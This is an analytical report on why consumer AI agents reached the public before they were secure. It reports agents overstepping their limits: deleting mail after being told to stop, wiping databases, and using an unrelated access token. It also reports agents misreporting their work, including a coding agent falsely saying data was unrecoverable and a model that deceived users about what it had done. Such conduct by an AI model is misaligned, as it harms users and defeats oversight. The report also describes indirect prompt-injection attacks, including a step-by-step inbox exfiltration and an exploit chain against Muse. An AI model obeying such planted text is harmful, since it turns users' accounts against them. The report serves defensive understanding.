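# Why consumer AI agents are adopted before they are secure, and how earlier security gaps closed

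## What are consumer AI agents, and how can they be turned against their users?

A consumer AI agent is a product that uses a language model to take actions for a private person, such as sending mail, buying things or deleting files, through accounts and tools the person has given it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot only produces text. It can help a person word an email, for example, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it on its own (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

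Meta released its agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill in forms and book travel. Three weeks later, OpenAI presented a line of "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. Its Atlas browser already had an agent mode that clicks and types on web pages as the user would.

Consumer AI agents are useful because they can read private accounts and act on them, which also makes them worth attacking. Programmers have known since 2022 that text from an outsider can redirect a language model, and companies started selling agents before fixing that weakness. Word-processor macros, the early web, connected devices and payment cards also reached the public before they were safe. The best available guide to what may happen with agents is how long each of these took to improve and what forced the improvement,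 though the comparison may prove to be a poor one.

### The loop

For years, "agent" had no agreed definition. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had collected 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is ordinary software that the model can call on, for instance to search an inbox or click a button.

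In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent and says that every agent has the same loop at its core. A controlling program assembles a prompt from the maker's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message. One task can take hundreds of tool calls.

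Most users look only at that last message. By then the agent may have sent mail or changed files. Bolin observes that for coding agents, the file changes are often the main output.

An email or a web page enters this process as a tool result, so it joins the same text as the user's request. Makers label the parts of the prompt by origin and train models to give some labels more weight than others. But models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from, because everything ends up in one sequence, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Almost every attack on agents exploits this weakness.

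### Permissions

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access. A permission lets an agent read an account or take a kind of action, either once or on a standing basis. Standing permissions usually come through connectors, which link the agent to another service. For example, the user signs in to a mail account once, and the agent can use it in later tasks. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compared Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command.

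Agents mostly get one-time permission by prompting the user before a risky step. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), Muse draws up a plan and acts once the user authorises it, and a second agent, Sentinel, helps check that it does nothing online without approval. ChatGPT's agent pauses before it completes a purchase. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) also describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites, in which the agent stops if the user switches to another tab.

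These controls rely heavily on the user paying attention. Another weakness is that a standing permission applies regardless of why the agent acts, so an agent allowed to send mail can do so whether the request came from its owner or from a stranger's message.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted several demonstrations against GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Goodside asked it to translate an English sentence into French, but the sentence contained an order to ignore the translation task and print something silly. GPT-3 followed that order, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks.

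The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the problem after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a program pastes a stranger's text into a database command, and the database runs part of the text as if the programmer had written it. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that such a separation looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the models of the time.

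Meanwhile, the public had found the weakness independently. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. People found this funny, and it was fairly harmless because the bot could only tweet.

In Goodside's demonstrations, the attacker typed the text directly into the model, which is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a page, message or file that the agent reads while doing a task for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on mock applications they built. Hidden text on a web page steered Bing Chat when a user opened the page beside the chat window. Some instructions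 that made Bing Chat end the session when a user typed them were not blocked when they came from a page.

Greshake and colleagues also built a mock mail assistant that could read messages, look up contacts and send mail. A single planted message made the assistant send the same message to others, and it could then take over any assistant that read it, spreading like a computer worm. The mail tests used prepared content and no real accounts, so they showed that such an attack could work but not how often it would. Still, the mock assistant broadly resembled the products that companies now sell.

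People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison blames some of the neglect of prompt injection on this confusion. A developer who thinks the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer has little reason to worry about an email assistant, but the person at risk from prompt injection is usually the user.

### An attack on an inbox

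Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise forty unread emails. The agent has a standing permission to read and send mail. An attacker wrote one of the forty, and somewhere in its text are instructions to find the user's tax documents and forward them to an outside address. (The case closely follows a hypothetical one in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).)

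On the first pass through the loop, the model outputs a request for the unread messages. The program fetches all forty, including the attacker's, and adds them to the prompt.

On the second pass, the model should write the summary, but the prompt now contains what looks like another part of the task, so the model requests a search for tax documents. The program runs the search because the user has given the agent access to the mailbox.

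On the third pass, the prompt also contains the documents, and the model outputs a request to email them as attachments to the attacker's address. The program sends the email, without any software malfunctioning in the ordinary sense or anyone stealing a password.

On the fourth pass, the model writes an accurate summary of the other thirty-nine messages. The user reads it and gets on with the day.

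That last step is easy to overlook. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a public competition around it, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In most of their scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks about urgent mail, and a fake marketing message gets the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Agents usually keep a log of their tool calls, but few people will read a long one after getting a sensible answer.

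The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a given test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. It ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have since had successors. Contestants could see the user's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is seldom true of real attackers, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That seems a little too optimistic, because the rates average clumsy attempts with skilful ones, and a real attacker can reuse whatever works. Attackers also get many chances against an agent that handles thousands of outside messages a day, so even a low success rate is a risk.

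Commercial products have had the same flaw. When a user asked the mail assistant Superhuman AI for a summary, one planted email could make it send out the contents of dozens of other messages (Willison, 2026, *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*). The company has since fixed the flaw.

### Three dangerous ingredients

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A mail account supplies all three, because it holds private material, anyone who knows the address can put text into it, and it can send messages.

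Removing any one of the three would have stopped the theft. If the agent could read mail but not send anything out, it would have found the tax documents but been unable to pass them to the attacker. If it had read only text its owner wrote, it would never have seen the attacker's instructions. An agent that browses strangers' pages in logged-out mode can encounter a lot of hostile text, but it has no access to a private account from which data could be stolen.

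The route by which data leaves is the hardest to spot, because an agent can send data without appearing to. For example, when an agent loads an image from an outside site, the request can carry data. Willison lists more than a dozen products that had this problem between April 2023 and June 2025. When researchers report such a leak, the maker usually closes that route. Makers cannot do so when a user creates the risk by connecting tools from several companies, each harmless alone.

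The trifecta covers theft but misses other kinds of harm. The attack on the deadline email sent nothing out. In another case, an automated attacker that OpenAI had built to test Atlas planted a message in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. That attack needed no secrets. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two broader conditions: a "source", meaning a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. By that standard, an agent is vulnerable if it reads untrusted text and can take any action worth misusing, and most useful agents do both.

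### Attacks and mistakes

A data leak occurs when private information reaches someone who should not have it. Data destruction occurs when an agent deletes or corrupts files, messages or records. Either can happen without an attacker. An agent asked to share holiday photos may attach the wrong folder, and one asked to clear out old mail may delete letters that its owner wanted to keep.

In the CBS News article *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the security expert Hed Kovetz explained that he would not give Muse or dots access to his accounts because agents "could be taken advantage of" or could go beyond what their users had told them to do.

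Attacks and mistakes need different remedies. A better filter for hostile text won't stop an agent from misunderstanding its owner, though a confirmation step or an undo button limits the damage in both cases. They also raise different questions about who should pay, since a mistake involves no criminal to blame. Both can look the same to the user, who may see only that a file is gone and the agent has reported the job done. Any count of incidents based on users' own accounts will therefore probably misclassify some of them.

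### Measuring the delay

To compare agents with older technologies, this report defines a security gap as the period when a product is in mass use but a publicly known class of attack or failure still works against its default settings. The gap ends when the product has a secure default, meaning a protection that is on for ordinary users without their doing anything, so a setting that careful people can find and switch on is not enough.

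The warning lag is the number of years from the first public demonstration of a weakness to a secure default for most users. The harm lag is the number of years from the first large loss caused by the weakness to that same default. So each history needs four dates: first demonstration, mass use, first large loss and secure default. Suppose researchers demonstrate an attack in 2000, the product reaches mass use in 2002, the first large loss comes in 2005 and makers switch on a protection for most users in 2009. The warning lag is nine years, the harm lag is four, and the security gap is seven, from mass use in 2002 to the secure default in 2009.

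A long warning lag does not prove negligence, because the product may have had very few users for part of that time. The harm lag is a fairer measure of how fast an industry reacts to clear damage, but it depends on what counts as a large loss, and it cannot be calculated if makers fixed the problem before one occurred.

The warning lag for agents began in September 2022, or in February 2023 if only indirect injection counts, and the choice makes little difference. It has not ended. Makers have switched on partial protections, such as confirmation requests and models trained against known attacks, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A secure default only has to stop the publicly known attacks from working against most people's settings, but agents do not have one yet. Their warning lag passed four years in September 2026, the month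 Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots.

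## How quickly have people taken up agents, and how much access do they give them?

OpenAI's first consumer agent cost $200 a month. Twenty months later, Meta released a free one, and about ten million people set up accounts within six weeks. Between the two releases, agents that had started with only a browser on the maker's servers gained access to people's mail, messages and files.

### From Operator to dots

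OpenAI released that first agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025 as a "research preview" for ChatGPT Pro subscribers (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so it could reach a private account only if the user signed in there.

In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, which could also use connectors for services such as Gmail. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes some of the requests OpenAI had in mind. One was to look at the user's calendar and give a briefing on upcoming client meetings, which requires access to private data. Another was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, which requires a way to pay.

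The search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in the same month. At first only subscribers to Perplexity's most expensive plan could use it, but the company made it free that October, when OpenAI launched its Atlas browser. Google began offering an agent in Chrome to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026. An agent in a person's everyday browser can often use sites where they are already signed in, so they may not have to grant it any new access.

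Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer working outside the big companies, published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay and renamed it several times before it went viral in late January 2026. It is free, and people install it on their own computers, connect it to a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and give it instructions through a messaging app. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made it quicker to install but left the sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code, off by default.

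Three more launches followed within about two months. Elon Musk's X released a test version of Grok Bot in August, Meta released Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI presented dots on 29 September. OpenAI limited dots to its Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

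### What the usage figures measure

By 2 March 2026 OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code that someone usually makes in order to change it. These numbers show that OpenClaw attracted a lot of attention from programmers, but they don't measure how many people use it. People can star a program without ever installing it, and many may run OpenClaw without starring it.

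The figures for Muse are better, though they measure different things. Muse had 83,000 downloads on American iPhones by 11 September (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). That was enough for second place in Apple's app chart. It then "exploded in popularity" after Meta's conference in late September (Huamani, 2026, *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*). By 1 October it had passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users, a level of uptake that only 23 apps had ever reported (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*).

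Three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The analytics firm Sensor Tower had estimated 10.2 million downloads in the United States within 40 days of launch. Only 11 other apps had done that, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Zuckerberg's figure is the company's count of accounts in two countries, while Sensor Tower's is an outside estimate of installations in one. App downloads would also miss people who use Muse through WhatsApp.

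Far fewer people kept using the app. Sensor Tower found that about 30% of new American users were still using it a week after they started. If that rate held for everyone who downloaded it, roughly 3 million of the 10.2 million stayed longer than a week. The figures from 1 October show a higher share, with 3 million weekly users for 5 million downloads, but many of those users had only just installed the app.

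Advertising also accounts for some of the growth. Sensor Tower estimated that Meta devoted 23% of its own advertising spending to Muse in September and 39% in the first weeks of October. Downloads driven by advertising are weaker evidence that people wanted an agent.

The number of accounts may matter more for security than the number of active users, because a permission can remain active after the user loses interest. Someone who tried Muse for an afternoon and forgot about it may have left it connected to a mailbox. None of these figures shows how many people connected a mailbox, a calendar, a payment card or health records, which would be the most useful number to have.

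Ten million accounts is about 3% of the population of the United States and Canada. That share is small, but it is enough people to make autumn 2026 a reasonable latest date for the start of mass use, and so of the security gap. The start could arguably be dated earlier, because ChatGPT's paying subscribers had an agent in 2025. The comparison with 11 other apps is the only like-for-like one available. Word processors and early browsers often came on disks or with a new computer, and connected devices were sold in shops, so their sales figures do not measure the same thing as free downloads in 40 days.

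### How access grows

The more an agent knows about its user, the better it works. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using one to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" in an interview for *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). People tend to give agents access in stages.

Users who tire of giving one-time approvals can often choose "always allow" instead. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, chose it when he first gave Muse access to his Facebook Marketplace profile to sell a keyboard. The profile contained his pickup address. He assumed Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, but he learned otherwise when a buyer turned up outside his house late at night.

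When Robb answered a question about Marketplace, he in effect also agreed to let Muse make deals and write to strangers in his name, using anything stored in the profile. Permissions usually apply to a whole app or account, but people think in terms of tasks, so a user can understand every word of a permission request and still misjudge what it covers. Robb reviews gadgets for a living, so most users will probably judge these requests no better than he did.

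On a Mac, the broadest permission is Full Disk Access, an Apple security setting that lets a program read other programs' data, including mail and messages. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, although he had not given it that access. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the integration was "entirely opt-in" and that users had to turn on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. Aten said he had granted neither. They may be describing different ways Muse could see messages, since a notification can display a message's text, but Grantham-Philips does not resolve the dispute. Apple has since announced new controls.

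Access can also grow without new permissions if an agent uses its existing ones more often. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When its owner is not working with it, it reads the connected apps to look for ways to help, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

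Dots use read-only tools for this background work, so a hostile email cannot make a dot send or delete anything at that stage. But the dot reads the email without its owner asking about mail, whereas the inbox attack described earlier could not begin until the user requested a summary. An always-on agent reads strangers' text all day, and how well its owner is protected depends on what the agent carries from that reading into later work, when it has other tools.

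OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules", which let owners decide what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check before a dot acts. The rules give finer control than "always allow", but they help only owners who write them well.

Withdrawing an agent's access is harder than granting it. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, gave Grantham-Philips the example of a credit card account. An agent with access can take in the whole transaction history within seconds, and if the user disconnects the account the next day, there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. The owner of a dot can stop it from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but that does not automatically delete information it received earlier. OpenAI accepts requests to delete personal data, though users' rights vary by place, and Meta lets Muse users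 delete their message history and some other information. With both companies, deleting copied data is a separate step from disconnecting an account, and a user who disconnects one may well believe the data has been deleted too.

### People who never signed up

When an agent reads someone's inbox or texts, Rivera pointed out, it also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". A friend who once emailed a medical worry or a copy of a passport is not asked for permission and usually can't know that an agent has read the message. The user gets the convenience, but their contacts share the risk. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who made the decision.

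The concern is greater because Meta also runs the networks on which many of these people talk to each other. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that 3.9 billion Meta users could feed Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts, with no way to opt out. That figure is roughly Meta's whole audience, but Muse had users only in North America that month, so it must have held details about only a small fraction of those people. The lack of an opt-out is the stronger point. Meta says that Muse learns about the people around a user from public information and from what the user has chosen to share, and that this information stays secure for each user. If so, one user's agent should not pass a friend's secrets to another user, but the friend still has no say in whether the agent learns them.

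People who don't use agents also deal with them directly. When a buyer who had not installed an agent arrived outside Robb's house at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb had no idea that anyone was coming.

### What makers told users about the risks

The bluntest warning came from OpenClaw, the project with the least to sell. One of its maintainers, who goes by Shadow, wrote on the chat service Discord that the software was "far too dangerous" for anyone who did not understand how to run a command line. Most of the public does not know how to use one, a text window in which programmers type instructions.

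OpenAI was more reassuring when it launched ChatGPT agent, telling users "You're always in control" and that the agent asks permission "before taking actions of consequence". *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* reported that OpenAI had trained the model to check with the user before any destructive or irreversible step. But a prompt injection can override that training.

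OpenAI was more open about prompt injection with Atlas. At the launch, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn "responsible usage". Willison thought the average user never learned to avoid viruses, and that the greatest progress came on phones, whose makers tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, warning people about prompt injection will not protect many of them. Two months after the launch, OpenAI described what a successful attack on an Atlas user could hypothetically do, including send money and delete files stored online.

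At launch, Meta presented Muse as safe and private, and stressed that each user's agent and data sit on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software (Ortutay). This separation should help keep customers' data apart, but it does little against an email containing planted instructions, because the agent itself brings the email onto the machine. Meta's help pages acknowledge that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", though people who arrive from an Instagram advertisement are unlikely to read those pages first.

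OpenAI launched dots a day after saying it had scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, a serious fault in an agent whose owner relies on its final message. Huamani reported that Altman did not mention the scrapped model on stage, or any security concerns about the company's most advanced models. Away from the keynote, Altman and other executives tried hard to reassure users that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that the company considers much better behaved. OpenAI also published its safety post for dots on launch day, promising at the top to "keep important decisions in your hands".

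## What harm have agents done so far?

By December 2026, consumer agents had sent a stranger to a user's house, deleted mail and messaged people without permission, almost always by mistake. Security researchers had found many ways to take over agents, but nobody had documented attackers using them to rob large numbers of people.

The evidence comes at four levels: a weakness that researchers have shown in a test, a weakness found exposed in real installations, an attack seen in the wild, and a documented loss to a user. News reports often don't distinguish between them. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, made a similar distinction in its February investigation of OpenClaw. It labelled most techniques "demonstrated" and the rest "realized", meaning that attackers have used them somewhere, though not necessarily against OpenClaw.

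### Weaknesses shown by researchers

In January 2026, as OpenClaw was going viral, researchers found that an attacker could take control of it if a user clicked one malicious link. People control OpenClaw through a page in their browser. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), OpenClaw would take a server address from a link, connect to it without asking and send it a token, a secret code that works like a password. With the token, an attacker could turn off OpenClaw's confirmation requests, escape its sandbox and run commands on the victim's computer. According to an advisory published by GitLab, keeping OpenClaw off the public internet did not prevent the attack, because the victim's own browser made the connection.

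OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw in a version released on 30 January, two days before the official record appeared. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. There is little sign that anyone exploited it. Genevois Informatique's *CVE 2026 25253* (2026), a copy of a vulnerability database, shows that the flaw was not on the American government's list of flaws known to be exploited, and puts the estimated chance of exploitation below 1%. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who lost control of a home computer this way may never have found out why.

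Days later, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a longer-lasting attack. Instructions planted in a web page made OpenClaw run a program that added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future prompts. The attacker could keep sending the agent commands after the original task was over.

Three flaws in Muse were disclosed within eleven weeks of its launch. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, revealed one in the Mac app on 21 September, four days after Meta released the app. Malware already running on the Mac could change an undocumented setting and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Columbus (2026) reported in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta removed the setting within a day. A Meta executive correctly stressed that the flaw did not let anyone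 attack a Mac remotely, but Wardle noted that criminals could get around this by tricking a user into pasting in a command.

The same week, news came out that an outside researcher had told Meta about another flaw, a way into a user's virtual machine, which holds data including emails and files. Meta first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Reuters was relaying a report by The Information, which had seen an internal Meta document. Reuters said Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, but did not say whether Meta had repaired the flaw.

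The security firm NebuSec published the most serious of the three on 20 November. If Muse opened a malicious web page, the page could alter the user's conversations and stored memories, and copy them to an outside server, without triggering an approval prompt. NebuSec then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in Linux, the operating system underneath, and took full control of the user's virtual machine. That gave it access to the saved files and the credentials for connected accounts, as well as control of Sentinel, the program that is supposed to check everything the agent sends out.

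Meta designed Muse on the assumption that someone might take over the agent, so it put the credentials and Sentinel out of the agent's reach. NebuSec says that each of these controls worked as designed and the attack still succeeded. The attack did not spread beyond one user's machine, so the isolation between customers held. NebuSec says that Muse's team has fixed everything it reported, but Meta had not confirmed this publicly when The Hacker News published *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026).

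Researchers at the security company Zenity hijacked five AI browsers with a single email, Notebookcheck reported. One was Anthropic's Claude, which they took over even in the mode that asks permission before acting. Stav Cohen, who leads the Zenity team, advises people to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent and to remove any access it does not need. OpenAI has scheduled another of the five, Atlas, to close on 9 August 2026.

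All these attacks worked on real products, so they are stronger evidence than the 2023 mock mail assistant. But we can't tell much from them about how often criminals do the same.

### Weaknesses found exposed

OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Some owners opened it to the internet, where anyone can find it by scanning. Estimates of how many did so range from about 21,000 to more than 500,000.

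The lowest count of exposed OpenClaw installations comes from Censys, a company that scans the internet. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, then counted 40,214, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026) reported more than 135,000 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, citing SecurityScorecard's research team. He noted that this was far above counts published the same day.

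The counts differ partly because OpenClaw was spreading very quickly. They also use different units. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations sat on 28,663 internet addresses, so a team that counts addresses will get a lower number than one that counts installations. Censys searched for two titles used by OpenClaw's control page, which would miss any installation whose page had another title. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the company updates its public dashboard every 15 minutes, so two journalists writing on the same day could quote different totals.

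None of this explains why the figures for late March differ so much. Censys found 63,070 live installations on 31 March, according to longform.social, while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a report of more than 500,000 for the same period. The second figure is about eight times the first, probably because the two counts measured different things. Longform.social's conclusion that exposure fell by 53% after February is hard to accept for the same reason, since it compares a SecurityScorecard figure with a Censys one. The real change could be much smaller or larger.

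Most of the exposed installations that Censys found still required a token for access, so their number overstates how many were open to anyone. The more alarming cases are far fewer. In January, according to MITRE, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages, read the stored credentials for connected apps and gave an agent commands.

SecurityScorecard said 63% of the installations it observed were vulnerable, but it matched only 1,493 installations, about 4%, to known vulnerabilities. It also linked 549 to "prior breach activity", which could include break-ins unrelated to OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard sells products that help companies find such weaknesses, and Constantinescu's article appeared on the site of Bitdefender, which sells antivirus software. Both companies have a commercial incentive to report large numbers, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong.

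Scans can also understate the risk. Longform.social points out that closing off an installation from the internet removes it from the count without changing what the agent is allowed to do. The one-click flaw also worked on these installations.

### Attacks seen in the wild

The clearest evidence of real attackers comes from OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, which give the agent instructions and code for new tasks. People share them through a public registry, ClawHub. On 26 January researchers showed how easily someone could abuse ClawHub by uploading a skill with a hidden malicious prompt and using flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, with more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, MITRE reported.

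Criminals soon began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub. In early February the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious, about 12%. It traced 335 of those to a single campaign. Antiy, a Chinese security company, later counted 1,184 malicious skills. In another audit of 2,556 skills, only 49, or about 2%, were judged likely malicious.

The counts depend heavily on when they were made, because the registry was growing fast and its maintainers were removing bad skills. They also depend on the definition of "malicious", since a badly written skill that mishandles passwords can look much like one built to steal them. Koi's result suggests that a few people uploaded hundreds of similar skills, which would mean there were fewer attackers than malicious skills.

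None of the three counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill, which is what matters most for users. Download figures would not establish that number either, because researchers had easily inflated one. In February, OpenClaw's maintainers began checking skills with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. That should catch familiar malware, but a skill can also do harm through instructions in ordinary English, which such scanners were not built to judge.

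Two academic studies measured prompt injection more broadly. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches. They found 12,075 cases, about one per 100,000 addresses, and about 3,300 more through two other search services.

Site operators themselves placed about 81% of the cases in the main collection, often to annoy or detect programs that copy their pages. Most cases were not attempts to steal from anyone. The most common instruction was for the model to return random numbers. Across the whole dataset, about 4,000 cases were meant to protect a site's content and about 3,000 to identify AI bots. Another 1,500 or so were meant to improve or damage a reputation, which could mislead someone who asks an agent for shopping advice.

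When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on such pages, the models rarely followed the instructions in them. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and the rate fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. The models were only asked to summarise a page, though, so the test does not show what an agent with access to a mailbox would do. A search for well-known phrases will also miss attackers who avoid them.

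Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, avoided the problem of wording by looking for text on GitHub that agents receive but people cannot see. In 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI. About two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

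Those 43 attacks were more skilful than most of the text on the open web. More than half targeted agents that a project's own maintainers use, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the target first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report about Google's Gemini coding tool that contained a hidden instruction for one of the project's agents to expose a secret access token.

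Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after a program removed the hidden comments. Both authors work for Radware, a security company that had more to gain from finding a large threat, so their figures are more trustworthy than most vendors' counts. But their method could not detect attacks in visible text, and GitHub agents are developer tools. No comparable count covers private email, where consumer agents do much of their reading and an attacker can write directly to one person.

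### Losses to users

The best-documented loss involving Muse is Matt Robb's keyboard sale, which brought a stranger to his house. No attacker was involved. The agent also appeared to offer another of his items for $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged when asked. Robb and the buyer made peace, and Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Meta discussed the episode with him, but Grantham-Philips reported no change to the "always allow" permission that had caused it.

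One OpenClaw user connected it to Discord and Telegram and complained that it then sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) includes this complaint in its study of OpenClaw security reports. The study found that failures of access control, such as weak logins or agents exceeding their permissions, made up 35.3% of the weaknesses reported, and injection of all kinds made up 16.7%. Access problems therefore seem to be about twice as common as injection in OpenClaw, although prompt injection gets most of the attention.

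The best-known case of data destruction by a consumer agent happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to shorten the prompt, and it lost the instruction to wait. OpenClaw started deleting mail and continued after Yue told it to stop from a phone. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

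The order to wait was only text in the prompt, and the program that ran the tools did not enforce it. A limit built into that program, such as a mail permission that does not allow deleting, would still have applied after the prompt was shortened.

People often cite two larger losses alongside Yue's, but both involved developer tools. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze, when it had been instructed to change nothing. The agent then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. Replit apologised and began separating test databases from live ones automatically. Its product is a borderline case because Replit also sells it to people who cannot program.

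In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent had run into a login problem while working on a test system, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the database. This also deleted the backups, which were in the same place. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

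These two cases are better evidence of what agents do with broad access than of the risk to private users. The protections that resulted from them would also help consumers. For example, a mail service that keeps deleted messages for a month protects its users in the same way Railway's deletion delay protects PocketOS.

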